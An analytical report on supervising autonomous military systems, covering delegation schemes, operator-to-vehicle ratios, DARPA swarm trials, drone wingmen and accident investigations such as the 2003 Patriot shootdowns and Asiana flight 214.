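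The operator can veto any of the 24 labels but has time to judge only one in each group of four before the deadline, because a second check would end too late, at 12 seconds. The other 18 labels go through unchecked. If the same 24 people appeared one at a time, 12.5 seconds apart, the operator could check every label and stop both errors. The deadline would have to be about 26 seconds to allow the same checks when four people appear together. A designer should therefore set the veto period for the busiest moment, because the average rate doesn't show how many people appear at once.

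Full delegation saves the most time but leaves both errors uncorrected. If one of the errors is an enemy labelled as friendly on the recommended road, the convoy drives into danger. The operator can reduce this risk by checking only the photographs from that road. If six of the 24 people are there, the check takes 36 seconds and brings the total to 66 seconds, still less than a third of the time consent requires. The check would not reveal an enemy the drones never photographed.

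The spare time helps only if the operator uses it well, for example to look for people the drones have missed. Rebensky's participants did not manage this under "veto", even though it gave them more time.

### Letting the machine or the operator move control

The division of control can change during a mission. In adaptive automation, the system decides when to take over a task or give it back, while in adaptable automation the operator decides.

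An adaptive system can switch control between operator and agent at set times, after a particular event, when the operator's performance drops, or when physiological measurements or a computer model suggest the operator is overloaded. For example, the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground. This switch has to be automatic because no pilot could approve it in time. The National Academies credit the system with saving several lives but note that it may make pilots complacent.

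Adaptive switching can also bring operators back into the loop by returning tasks to them at intervals. In a 2004 experiment, Kaber and Endsley varied the level of automation and the time people spent under it. The level mainly affected situation awareness, while the time mainly affected workload. Regular periods of manual control may therefore help with workload more than with awareness.

According to Jessica Johnson's *Teaming With Technology* (2025), people supervising robots in experiments by de Visser and Parasuraman reported less workload with help that adapted to the situation than with constant help or none. They also came to trust the adaptive help more than the constant help.

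However, Johnson also describes experiments by Sauer and colleagues in which switching triggered by poor performance sometimes increased workload, fatigue and anxiety, compared with switching triggered by events or chosen by the operator. Operators who know they will lose control if they make a mistake may worry about making one. The switch also comes when they are already struggling, and they then have to keep track of what the system has taken over.

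With adaptable automation, operators make the switch themselves, so it doesn't surprise them and they can prepare for it, for example by checking the fuel before taking back a drone. Sauer's participants used more active strategies and felt more confident under high stress when they controlled the switching. In a less stressful setting, none of the methods clearly improved performance on the main task. A 2021 review by Calhoun, cited by the National Academies, found that the few experiments comparing the two approaches generally favoured adaptable automation on workload, performance and user preference. The Army aviators likewise understood the situation better when they chose their own handovers than when the system forced the change.

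The weakness of adaptable automation is that operators who most need help may be too busy to ask for it. If reassigning a drone takes ten seconds, someone with three urgent alarms may put it off. For most tasks, it seems best to let the operator decide ordinary transfers of control and let the system act alone only in emergencies that develop too quickly for a person. In cases between these two, the system could offer to take a task and let the operator accept with one button.

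### How far to trust the pooled results

Johnson pooled 35 studies published between 2000 and 2025 and found that switching control during a task improved several outcomes, compared with fixed automation or manual control:

| Outcome | Average benefit (Hedges' *g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
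| Lower workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

Average trust also rose, by 0.40. These figures should not guide design decisions on their own. Johnson gives them all as approximate, and all three intervals extend exactly 0.25 in each direction, which is unlikely when different studies of different sizes measured each outcome.

The comparisons are also too broad. Some of the studies compared switching with manual control, so part of the benefit may come from the automation rather than the switching. The averages combine switching by the system with switching by the operator, so they cannot show which works better. Johnson reports larger gains when a switch responded to the operator's state than when it responded to performance. This agrees with Sauer's findings, but the comparison is between studies that also differed in other ways.

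Johnson concludes that adaptive automation reduces the out-of-the-loop problem. The pooled safety benefit gives some support to this, but it combines measures of responses to critical events, situation awareness and recovery from failures. Only two of the studies had people do the task by hand afterwards. One found no difference in manual skill, and the other found a slight decline after adaptive automation.

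### Delegation by named plays

In a third approach, similar to a sports team's playbook, the operator calls a named plan that both parties know, and the agent works out the details within agreed limits. Christopher Miller proposed this for automation in 2000 and developed it with Raja Parasuraman in a 2007 article.

In a play called "Watch crossing", for instance, a drone might circle a bridge at 2,000 feet, report each vehicle, and return when it has just enough fuel to get home. The operator picks the bridge and can change any of the other settings. For a routine job, calling the play might take two choices and ten seconds. The operator could also tell the drone to follow the first truck that crosses, leaving the exact flight path to the agent.

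Plays remove much of the ambiguity in an order such as "keep an eye on the bridge", because the team has already made the choices the order leaves unstated. The operator can also check the agent's behavior against the play. If "Watch crossing" always means flying at 2,000 feet, a drone at 1,000 feet is doing something wrong or unusual. Adaptive and adaptable automation shift control of a function between operator and agent, whereas a play also specifies the goal and the limits on how the agent may pursue it.

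In experiments summarised by the National Academies, plays reduced workload, even in unpredictable conditions and when the available plays did not suit the situation. The committee also reports that plays are easy to understand and work for operators controlling several drones. Operators may still be tempted to use a familiar play when they need a new plan, so designers have to make it easy to change a play or give a direct order.

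The committee lists the effect of plays on situation awareness as an open question. It warns that operators who queue long sequences of tasks may be less likely to notice when they need to intervene. An operator who has called three plays in 30 seconds knows what each drone should be doing, but may not know whether it is succeeding. Experimenters could test this by making one drone fail halfway through a play and comparing how quickly operators take over when they have called plays with how quickly they do so when they have approved each step.

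## Military trials with one operator and several vehicles

Delegation lets one operator direct more vehicles, but each vehicle still needs some attention. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate how many robots one person can handle, a number they call fan-out. It depends on how long a robot works acceptably while the operator ignores it, and how long the operator needs to deal with it:

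$$\text{vehicles per operator} = \frac{\text{time left alone}}{\text{time per interaction}} + 1$$

If a drone can fly alone for 50 seconds and each interaction takes 10 seconds, one operator can handle 50/10 + 1, or 6, drones. The operator spends 10 seconds on each of the other five drones and returns to the first when its 50 seconds are up.

If each drone takes 10 seconds of an operator's time every minute, six drones keep the operator busy every second. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Under a 70% limit, the operator could handle only four drones.

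Delays reduce the number too. An operator who turns from one drone to another has to remember what the new one was doing, which lengthens the interaction. A drone may also have to wait, either because the operator is busy with another one or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time to the interaction time. With invented delays, the example becomes:

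| | Calculation | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| No delays | 50/10 + 1 | 6 |
| 5 seconds to switch attention | 50/15 + 1 | 4.3 |
| 5 seconds to switch and 10 seconds of waiting | 50/25 + 1 | 3 |

The revised formula gives only an upper limit, and it is partly circular because the time a drone waits depends on how many others the operator controls. A delay measured with four drones would probably be too long for two and too short for eight.

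### Simulator tests of the estimate

Cummings and Mitchell measured the delays with 12 people, mostly officers or officer cadets, who each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. The drones flew by themselves, but the operators had to change the plans when something unexpected happened. Including the delays lowered the estimated number of drones per operator by 36% to 67%, depending on how much help the software gave. The estimate fell by 36% even when the software armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

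Problems the operator had not noticed accounted for 63% of the delay in easier missions and 72% in harder ones, far more than queues did. The researchers recorded a problem as unnoticed if the operator was doing nothing else at the time, so these figures may include some silent thinking. Only three people used each version of the software, which makes comparisons between versions uncertain. One version suggested schedule changes to prevent busy periods later, and its users became so absorbed in these suggestions that they neglected the drones that needed attention at that moment.

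The time a robot can be left alone depends on the operator as well as the robot. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, had people search simulated mazes with 18 robots and counted how many were moving at once. The average was 1.5 for robots that stopped at every obstacle and 5.1 for robots that could plan a path around nearby ones. With fewer obstacles, the average for the planning robots rose to 9.1. When a smaller display forced people to scroll, the planning robots' average fell from 5.1 to 4.0.

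Olsen and Wood first tried to measure how long each robot could run without a user, but this overestimated how long robots ran alone in actual use. People often redirected a robot before it got stuck, or gave it only short trips because they did not trust it with longer ones. An operator who checks a drone every 20 seconds when it could fly alone for 50 can handle three drones instead of six. The simulated robots never crashed, so operators of real vehicles may be even warier.

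### One commander and a swarm

According to *GURU* (2026), military uncrewed aircraft have normally needed at least one operator each. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has tried to reverse that ratio. In its CODE programme, one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or satellite navigation. Its OFFSET programme involved swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots for use in cities.

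Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. Their evidence is from OFFSET's final exercise, held in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, an army base with a mock town for training. Small, inexpensive drones and ground robots had to explore the town, find a high-value target and secure it. Printed tags represented civilians, enemies and explosives, and some tags could disable a robot that came too close.

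By the fan-out formula, an operator who spent 10 seconds on each of 100 robots in turn would leave each one unattended for 16.5 minutes. The drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. If each order went to ten robots, the operator would have ten groups to attend to, and each group would be unattended for 90 seconds.

The commander worked mainly with groups of robots. A virtual-reality headset showed a model of the town, in which the commander could launch stages of a prepared plan or issue "tactics", which resemble the named plays described earlier. For example, the commander could order a survey of a building and let the software choose suitable robots nearby. The robots planned their own routes, tried to get past obstructions and returned when their batteries ran low. The commander could also select particular robots, stop them, or nudge one that was stuck, but never steered them by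 hand.

The tags made identification easier than it would be in combat. A robot read the code on a tag and looked up what the tag represented, so the commander did not have to decide whether a blurred photograph showed a soldier or a civilian. In the experiment with four drones labelling people, checking the agents' labels was a large part of the operator's work. A swarm that sent its commander a hundred uncertain photographs would be much harder to supervise than one that read tags.

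### When the commander was overloaded

Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. They counted 60 or more on a 100-point scale as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) showed overload, or about 31 minutes in 17 hours. They report 3.2%, apparently because they divided by the number of normal estimates instead of the total. Overload occurred in eight of the 12 shifts they measured.

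The worst periods had different causes:

| Period | What the commander was doing | Overload |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November, first 35 minutes | Launching as many robots as possible in front of official visitors | 16% of estimates |
| 16 November, 10:43 | Working out which robots were still active and which needed batteries | 3 minutes 35 seconds without a break |
| 17 November, 12:44 | Trying to give orders while the network and software kept failing | 4 minutes 15 seconds without a break |

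The longest overload came when the commander had no more than 30 simulated robots. Less than an hour later, over 100 simulated robots had tasks at once, and the workload estimates mostly stayed in the normal range. Workload on that shift therefore depended more on failures and uncertainty about what the robots were doing than on the number of robots. The highest single estimate, on 16 November, also came while the commander was trying to find out whether returning robots had finished their tasks or had been disabled.

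Preparing an order raised the commander's workload more than carrying out the ready-made plan did. In the Oregon State University interview *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams explains that workload rose while the commander adjusted an order, called a play, and dropped once it was sent. Launching the plan hardly changed workload because the commander only had to press a button. This is encouraging for delegation, but it also means that a mission full of surprises would be more demanding, because a plan made in advance cannot cover them.

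The 3.1% figure is a rough estimate. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers did not measure visual workload and used an average from a model of an older laboratory task. One commander considered vision the largest part of the job. If visual workload was often higher than that average, the true share of overload was higher too. On the other hand, stress raises heart rate and breathing, and the researchers think it inflated their estimates of physical effort. The noise meter also kept failing, so they replaced its bad readings with random values from a plausible range.

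The commanders' own ratings averaged 33 out of 100, while the estimates averaged about 47. They gave ratings only about every ten minutes, and one commander missed a rating during a busy spell on 17 November. Neither measure is clearly right, but both suggest that the job was manageable most of the time.

### How far the demonstration supports "yes"

The exercise showed that one person could give useful orders to a large group of robots outdoors, in bad weather and with unreliable communications. The exercise is weaker evidence that one person can supervise 100 real robots at once. On 16 November, the commander sent out 74 different real robots in the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once. The later total of 103 includes simulated robots and counts every robot used during the shift, not just those active at the same time. On 17 November, the swarm of more than 100 was entirely simulated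 because the network had failed.

The largest group of real robots, 140, was in the launch area on 18 November, when two commanders shared the work. Adams and colleagues measured the workload of only one commander, and it never reached overload. They suggest that dividing the town between two people helped. It may have, but network failures also kept many robots on the ground that day, and this commander generally had a lower workload than the other.

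"One person" also counts only the person giving orders, so it understates how many people an army would need. Others watched for safety hazards, changed batteries and ran the computer that passed on the orders, and a team leader helped decide which tactics to use. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team that divided the human work into five roles. Its commander followed the situation, an operator turned the plan into orders, and a "swarm health engineer" monitored the network and individual robots. The engineer thus took on the job of working out the condition of individual robots, which had overloaded the first team's single commander.

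Both commanders had also helped to develop the system and had been on the project since 2017. A military operator would be trained too, but these two knew the software well enough to repair some faults during a mission. On 17 November, one of them fixed a missing display and later changed a communication setting to restore the robots' position data, while an ordinary operator would have had to call for help.

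Adams and colleagues write that the commanders completed their missions, but they set out to measure only forms of workload. A commander can have a manageable workload while the swarm searches slowly or misses half the targets. To judge joint performance, readers would need to know how much of the town the robots searched, how many targets they found, how many robots were lost, and how a team with more operators would have done.

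A separate DARPA contest, held in tunnels and caves, allowed each team one human supervisor. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team that planned for very little human involvement. In its first contest, the robots sometimes misidentified objects or reported the wrong location for them. The supervisor noticed these errors, and the team then changed its system to let a person intervene. The supervisor's workload rose substantially as the fleet grew, until improvements to the interface reduced it.

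### Fighter pilots and drone wingmen

Unlike a swarm commander, who can give the robots full attention, a fighter pilot also has to fly an aircraft. The US Air Force wants its pilots to direct uncrewed jets called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, or drone wingmen. It has ordered two designs into production, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44, and plans to have at least 500 of the aircraft by 2032, according to Trevithick's *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (2026).

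Tests with crewed fighters have only recently begun. Newdick (2026), in *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*, reported in September that Anduril was still working towards a true demonstration of teaming. Two aircraft can fly side by side without the crew or software of either one directing the other. In early October, an F-22 pilot took control of an FQ-44 in flight, which the Air Force announced later that month (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). The pilot gave the drone "high-level directives" rather than flying it by remote control (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*).

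The October test showed that the radio link and controls worked between these two aircraft and that a pilot could use them in the air. Because it involved only one drone, it could not show how many a pilot can handle. It also could not show whether the pair would fight better than two crewed fighters, or than a lone F-22 whose pilot had no drone to control. According to *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026), the Air Force was preparing to use the drones in a large exercise, Emerald Flag, for the first time. An exercise with many aircraft can reveal problems that would not arise with a single pair, such as several drones needing a decision at once.

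Proposals for how many drones each fighter should direct have ranged from three to eight, and Trevithick writes that the Air Force's current expectation is unclear. In the earlier fan-out example, a drone needs 10 seconds of every 60, or a sixth of the operator's attention. If flying the fighter and watching for threats takes half the pilot's attention, the other half is enough for three drones. With eight, each drone would get only a sixteenth of the pilot's attention, so it would have to operate alone for 150 seconds between interactions. That may be easy on the way to the battle but impossible once missiles are in the air, when the pilot's own aircraft will also need more attention.

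One pilot can therefore realistically control eight drones only if the drones can handle the most dangerous minutes largely by themselves, or if one order can direct several of them. Either arrangement gives the drones more freedom, so the pilot has to predict what they will do.

### Tablets, helmets and too much data

Work on the controls has concentrated on tablet-like touchscreens in the cockpit. A touchscreen can show a map, but the pilot has to look down and free a hand to use it, which could be a serious drawback in a turning fight.

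One proposed alternative is to show information on the pilot's visor. Sampson (2026) reports in *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen* that the manufacturer BAE Systems showed a prototype helmet in July 2026, Project Intuity, which projects data from several sources onto the visor. The company intends it to help pilots cope with more information, but its own description of the prototype is not evidence that it does. The visor saves the pilot from looking down, but every symbol on it competes for attention with the view outside. In the Army aviators' experiment, an extra panel also seemed to draw attention away from another task. The visor is mainly a display, so the pilot would still need a way to give orders, such as the touchscreen or a few fixed spoken commands.

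On 1 December 2026, Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, warned at a conference that "we risk drowning people in the data" once everything is connected. Trevithick reports that Cropsey, speaking generally rather than about the drones, described operators as already overwhelmed. He wants battle decisions to be largely intuitive and compared the ideal interface to a phone, which is complex inside but simple to use.

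The warning deserves some weight because it comes from an office that is buying the drones and has little reason to exaggerate their problems. But it is a judgement, not a measurement, and it gives no threshold for how much data is too much. The comparison with a phone is also limited, because people rarely have to predict what their phone will do next or decide whether it has chosen the right target. In the Oregon State University interview, Adams similarly points out that customers at a cash machine don't need to know how the bank moves the money. That is true as long as the machine is reliable, but a pilot whose drone has misidentified an aircraft may need the detail that a simpler display leaves out.

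Cropsey's concern and the case for transparency are compatible if the display changes with the decision. While a drone flies to its station, the pilot may need only its position. If it requests permission to fire, the pilot needs to see what it has identified and how, and which friendly aircraft are nearby. But the designer has to predict which details will matter, and may be wrong in unfamiliar situations.

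### What operators say about trust and control

The workload figures don't explain why the swarm commanders felt strained. In a debrief after the exercise, one described feeling "red lined" when having to keep choosing robots by hand. The software that assigned robots to tasks did not distinguish properly between real and simulated ones. On one shift, the commander had to select only simulated drones, knowing that a mistake could launch real ones near the safety crew. Both commanders found this kind of selection stressful.

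The commander could not predict which robots the software would choose and therefore took back control, which raised workload. The robots could still have run unattended for as long as before, but the commander could no longer rely on the software that managed them. A setting that kept the software from assigning real robots would have helped more than a faster menu for choosing robots.

In the interview, Adams says that neither commander ever felt unable to continue. This is consistent with feeling "red lined", since a person can reach their limit for a few minutes and still finish the job. Planners who asked only whether people could continue would have missed the part of the system that most needed fixing.

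Trust is a concern for the pilots too. The Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, argued in a report that the Air Force has to build trust if it wants to add drone wingmen (Losey, 2022, *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says*). Trevithick links to reports that Navy pilots need to gain that trust by flying with the drones, and that Marines still find it hard to make sure the drones don't hit crewed aircraft. The Marines' difficulty suggests that some caution is justified. A pilot who keeps checking how close a drone is may have an accurate view of its abilities, in which case persuading that pilot to relax would be a mistake.

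These accounts come from two developers, a think tank and military officials, so they cannot show what most pilots want. A useful survey would ask pilots about specific events soon after a flight, for example which of the drone's actions surprised them, when they checked on it without needing to, and which decisions they would rather have made themselves or left to it. General ratings of trust would be harder to interpret, because a pilot may trust a drone to hold formation but not to choose a target.

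### Soldiers and robotic combat vehicles

In 2020, the US Army tested robotic combat vehicles at Fort Carson, Colorado. Soldiers riding in modified Bradley fighting vehicles remotely controlled converted armoured carriers. Each robot needed two operators, one to drive it and one to work its sensors and weapon.

The fan-out formula predicts this for vehicles with little autonomy. A driver who has to steer continuously can handle only one vehicle. Watching for targets also takes continuous attention, so it requires a second person. The two have to coordinate because the view from the sensors changes whenever the vehicle moves. Robots on rough ground have more obstacles to avoid than drones in open sky, so results from drones are a poor guide to how soon one soldier could manage several of these vehicles.

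The arrangement may still be worthwhile because the soldiers are further from enemy fire. A commander might accept slower driving and more operators per vehicle in exchange for fewer casualties. Fan-out doesn't measure this benefit or how well the vehicles do their task.

### What a more informative trial would measure

Field trials expose teams to failures that would be hard to anticipate in a laboratory. At Fort Campbell, cold weather threatened to stop the headset's hand controllers from working, so the commanders kept them warm inside their clothing. Robots blocked each other in the crowded launch area. In strong winds, one older model of drone began falling out of the sky, and the commander could not recall the others until their position data came back. These events affected communication, understanding and control at the same time, and the barriers are likely to occur together in real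 operations too.

It is hard to tell from these military trials which barrier did the most harm. Because visitors were present on 16 November, the commander stepped in early when robots blocked each other, instead of waiting for the blockage to clear as usual. The high workload that morning could have come from the size of the swarm, the blockages or the wish to impress the visitors.

Olsen and Goodrich suggest giving an operator more and more robots until the results stop improving. For drone wingmen, the same pilots could fly comparable missions with no drones and then with one, three, five and eight, in varying order. Testers would measure targets found, friendly aircraft lost, time to respond when a drone failed, and workload. If results levelled off at three drones, five more would add cost and data without helping the team. Missions with two people in the cockpit would show whether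 a second operator raises the limit.

That many flights would be expensive, and nobody should make a drone fail dangerously close to a pilot. Most of the trials could run in simulators, where Cropsey also wants trial and error to happen before pilots take risks in the air. Testers could then use a smaller number of real flights to check whether the delays, surprises and failures match those in the simulator. Olsen and Wood also offer a cheaper measure, which is to give operators more robots than they can use and count how many are active on average. The OFFSET team already logged active robots, but lost radio links, disabled robots and flat batteries also lowered that count, so testers would have to record why each robot was idle.

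## Accident investigations

Accident investigators study failures too dangerous to stage in an experiment, and they can spend months working out what each person saw and believed. In the best-documented accidents with highly automated systems, someone usually had the authority to intervene but misunderstood what the machine was doing or had too little time to find out.

### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

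Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at them. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were assigned to shoot down ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar.

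The first shootdown killed both crew members of a British Tornado returning to Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. on 23 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The pilot had just begun to descend when a Patriot battery's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The system sent the aircraft an electronic request for identification and got no reply. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide, and they launched a missile. Their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

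By then, several other protections had already failed:

- The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had a fault that the crew did not know about. The inquiry thought it had probably lost power.
- Patriot could also have recognised a second, unencrypted identification signal, but the battery did not have the codes loaded.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Its crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery, and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.
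- The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world instead of the known threat from Iraq. They were so broad that a descending Tornado met them.

The inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the operators had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. But waiting could have killed the operators if the target had been a real missile. Their decision added little protection, because nearly everything they knew about the target came from the same system whose classification they had to check.

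After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes how this precaution contributed to the second shootdown, in April. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of air defence systems such as Patriot. The events went as follows:

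1. Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile.
2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare.
3. The batteries were in automatic mode, which the director did not know or did not remember. The first available launcher fired.
4. Near the end of its flight, the missile switched on its own seeker. There was no ballistic missile to find, and it hit a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing the pilot.

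Operators could still have aborted the missile in flight. An Army board decided that the operators had enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley does not say how many seconds the operators had.

US Central Command's investigation concluded that two batteries and a command centre mistook the F/A-18 itself for an Iraqi missile (The Washington Post, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, 2004). Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, explains that Patriot radars operating close together could create a false missile track when they followed the same aircraft. The two accounts may describe the same error.

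### What the Patriot investigators blamed

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command attributed the loss of the Tornado to its transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement. The British inquiry listed those rules among eight contributory factors. The British finding is more useful because if one crew can follow the rules and still shoot down a friendly aircraft, the next crew may do the same.

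The Defense Science Board (2005) identified three shortfalls. First, the identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Second, air defence systems did not share enough data. Third, Patriot operated largely automatically, and its operators were trained to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack but not this war. In 30 days, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

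With so few real targets, even very rare errors made up a large share of the launches. Patriot fired on friendly aircraft only twice in 41,000 sorties, or about once in 20,500. But those two firings were 18% of its 11 engagements. If Iraq had launched 900 ballistic missiles and Patriot had made the same two errors, they would have been only 0.2% of its engagements. How far an operator should trust an alarm therefore depends on how common real threats are, as well as on how accurate the software is. (Ding counts three errors in 12 engagements, because he includes a US F-16 pilot who fired on a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to the aircraft.)

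The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. Hawley thinks this is hard, because people are poor at watching a system that is nearly always right. He adds that Patriot's designers took its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for defence against nuclear missiles, and gave operators few points at which to influence it. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army also cut training and staffed its crews with less experienced people. Training before the 2003 war relied too much on rote drills.

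Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have prevented many of the errors, since they would still have had very little time and information to overrule the system. The Tornado case supports Ding. The British inquiry described the crew as fully trained, although it criticised what the training covered. It also thought a wider view of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. The F/A-18 case fits Hawley's argument better, because a director who had automatic mode clearly in mind would not have given that order.

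### Asiana flight 214 and mode confusion

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 with 307 people on board, hit a sea wall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in 2014.

The pilot flying was an experienced captain but had fewer than 45 hours on the 777, and an instructor sat in the other seat. The airport's radio guidance for the descent was out of service, so they were landing by eye, and the aircraft was too high. At about 1,600 feet, the pilot selected a mode that takes the aircraft to a preset altitude. That altitude was 3,000 feet, set in case they had to abandon the landing, so the aircraft started to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

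Together, these actions put the autothrottle, which normally controls the engines to maintain a chosen speed, into a "hold" mode, in which it leaves the levers where the pilot has put them. The display showed the change, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed it. The pilot flying believed the autothrottle was still controlling the speed, which fell from a target of 137 knots to about 103.

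Any of the pilots could have called for more power, and they had over a minute to do it. At 500 feet, roughly half a minute before impact, the aircraft was descending too fast with its engines at idle, and airline procedure required the crew to abandon the landing. A low-speed alert sounded about 11 seconds before impact. The crew pushed the thrust levers forward a few seconds later, but the aircraft could not regain speed in time.

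The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's mismanaged descent, the unintended loss of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of the speed and the late attempt to abandon the landing. It also blamed the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had not explained well enough. Fatigue and non-standard communication between the pilots contributed too.

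Nadine Sarter and David Woods had studied this kind of mistake in the 1990s. A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the mode the machine is in. Mode confusion is the misunderstanding that causes it. Sarter and Woods pointed out that advanced automation can change modes without a direct command, for example when it reaches a preset altitude. The operator then has to keep track of these changes too.

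The Asiana pilot's mental model of the 777's autothrottle was wrong. In most situations, the autothrottle protects the aircraft's speed and can even switch itself on if the aircraft gets too slow, but it does not do so in hold mode. A pilot could therefore fly many landings without discovering the error.

The order to bring the launchers to ready was also a mode error. In semi-automatic mode it would have been a harmless preparation, but in automatic mode it was an order to fire. The order was short, standard and easy to hear. A fixed command is safe only if it has the same effect in every mode, or if the person giving it can see which mode is active.

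Handovers make mode confusion more likely, because the new operator has not seen the earlier mode changes. AVweb's *Reaper Spins While Pilot Runs Checklist* describes a US Air Force pilot who had just received control of an MQ-9 Reaper drone from the launch team. The pilot was confused about the autopilot's mode, disconnected the autopilot and carried on with the handover checklist. That left the drone in a manual landing mode without stall protection, with its nose up and the engine at 30% power. The drone stalled, and when the pilot applied full power instead of lowering the nose, it went into a spin.

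### Uncrewed boats

In July 2025, an autonomous boat stalled during a US Navy test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another autonomous boat hit the side of the stalled boat, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water, according to Jeans, reporting for Reuters. A few weeks earlier, an autonomous boat had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain fell into the water, but was rescued and declined medical treatment.

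One person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both incidents involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. The Navy and the boats' makers declined to comment. A single anonymous account is weak evidence of what caused the incidents, and this one doesn't cover what the operators believed or whether anyone had time to stop the second boat.

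An earlier collision on Lake Erie is much better documented, because the NTSB published a report in October 2026, summarised in *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026). On 10 August 2024, a 16-foot research boat belonging to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) was holding its position automatically, returning whenever it drifted more than 150 feet. A 45-foot motorboat ran into it, and the research boat became stuck in one of the motorboat's propeller units. One person had a minor injury.

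Only about a foot of the research boat's hull showed above the water, and the boat had no horn. The NTSB thought that the equipment on local pleasure boats was unlikely to detect it. A remote pilot on shore was monitoring the boat only passively, and the boat could not assess nearby traffic or steer out of the way, so in effect neither was keeping a lookout.

Soon after the collision, NOAA said it monitored the boat remotely every 20 minutes, according to Marine Industry News' *Collision between a boat and uncrewed vessel raises safety concerns*. A motorboat travelling at 20 knots covers a nautical mile in three minutes, so a pilot who looks only once every 20 minutes has a 15% chance of looking during that time. The NTSB recommended that NOAA match its monitoring of each boat to the boat's surroundings, its mode of operation and how much it can do for itself.

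### Comparing the cases by barrier

| Case | Language | Understanding | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | Only a relayed radio link to headquarters | The crew trusted a classification based on criteria that were too broad | About one minute to decide |
| F/A-18 | "Ready" sounded like preparation but meant "fire" | The director did not have automatic mode in mind | Only the missile's flight time to abort it |
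| Asiana 214 | The pilots did not announce their settings in the standard way | They thought the autothrottle was maintaining the speed | Over a minute, but they acted only at the end |
| Lake Erie | No sound signal to warn other boats | Other boaters could hardly detect the boat | A pilot who monitored passively and a boat that could not avoid traffic |

Poor understanding played a part in every case, but it did different kinds of harm. The Asiana pilots had full authority and enough time, but saw no reason to use either until it was too late. More time would have helped the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado only if it had brought new information, such as a change in the aircraft's path.

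Language had the clearest effect in the F/A-18 case. Separate commands for "prepare" and "allow automatic firing" might have prevented that loss even if the director had still forgotten the mode. The same change would not have helped the Tornado. Four accidents are too few to rank the barriers, especially as investigators describe how causes combined without measuring how much each contributed.

### Hindsight and "human error"

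Someone who knows how an accident ended can easily pick out the signals that mattered. Hawley accuses the Army board of this hindsight bias for deciding that the evidence had been sufficient to abort the missile. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that investigators reached a similar conclusion about USS *Gettysburg*, which shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024. They judged the error entirely avoidable, but they also found that the captain had lost situation awareness and that the crew could not restore it, so avoiding the error would have required knowledge the captain lacked.

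Investigators can check for hindsight bias by putting other operators in the same position. In 2015, a Reaper crashed after an engine bearing failed. Its crew missed the high oil pressure that could have warned them, and there was no audible alarm. Other crews missed the signs too when they re-created the conditions for the investigation, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. This suggests that the original crew missed the warning because there was no alarm, not because they were careless.

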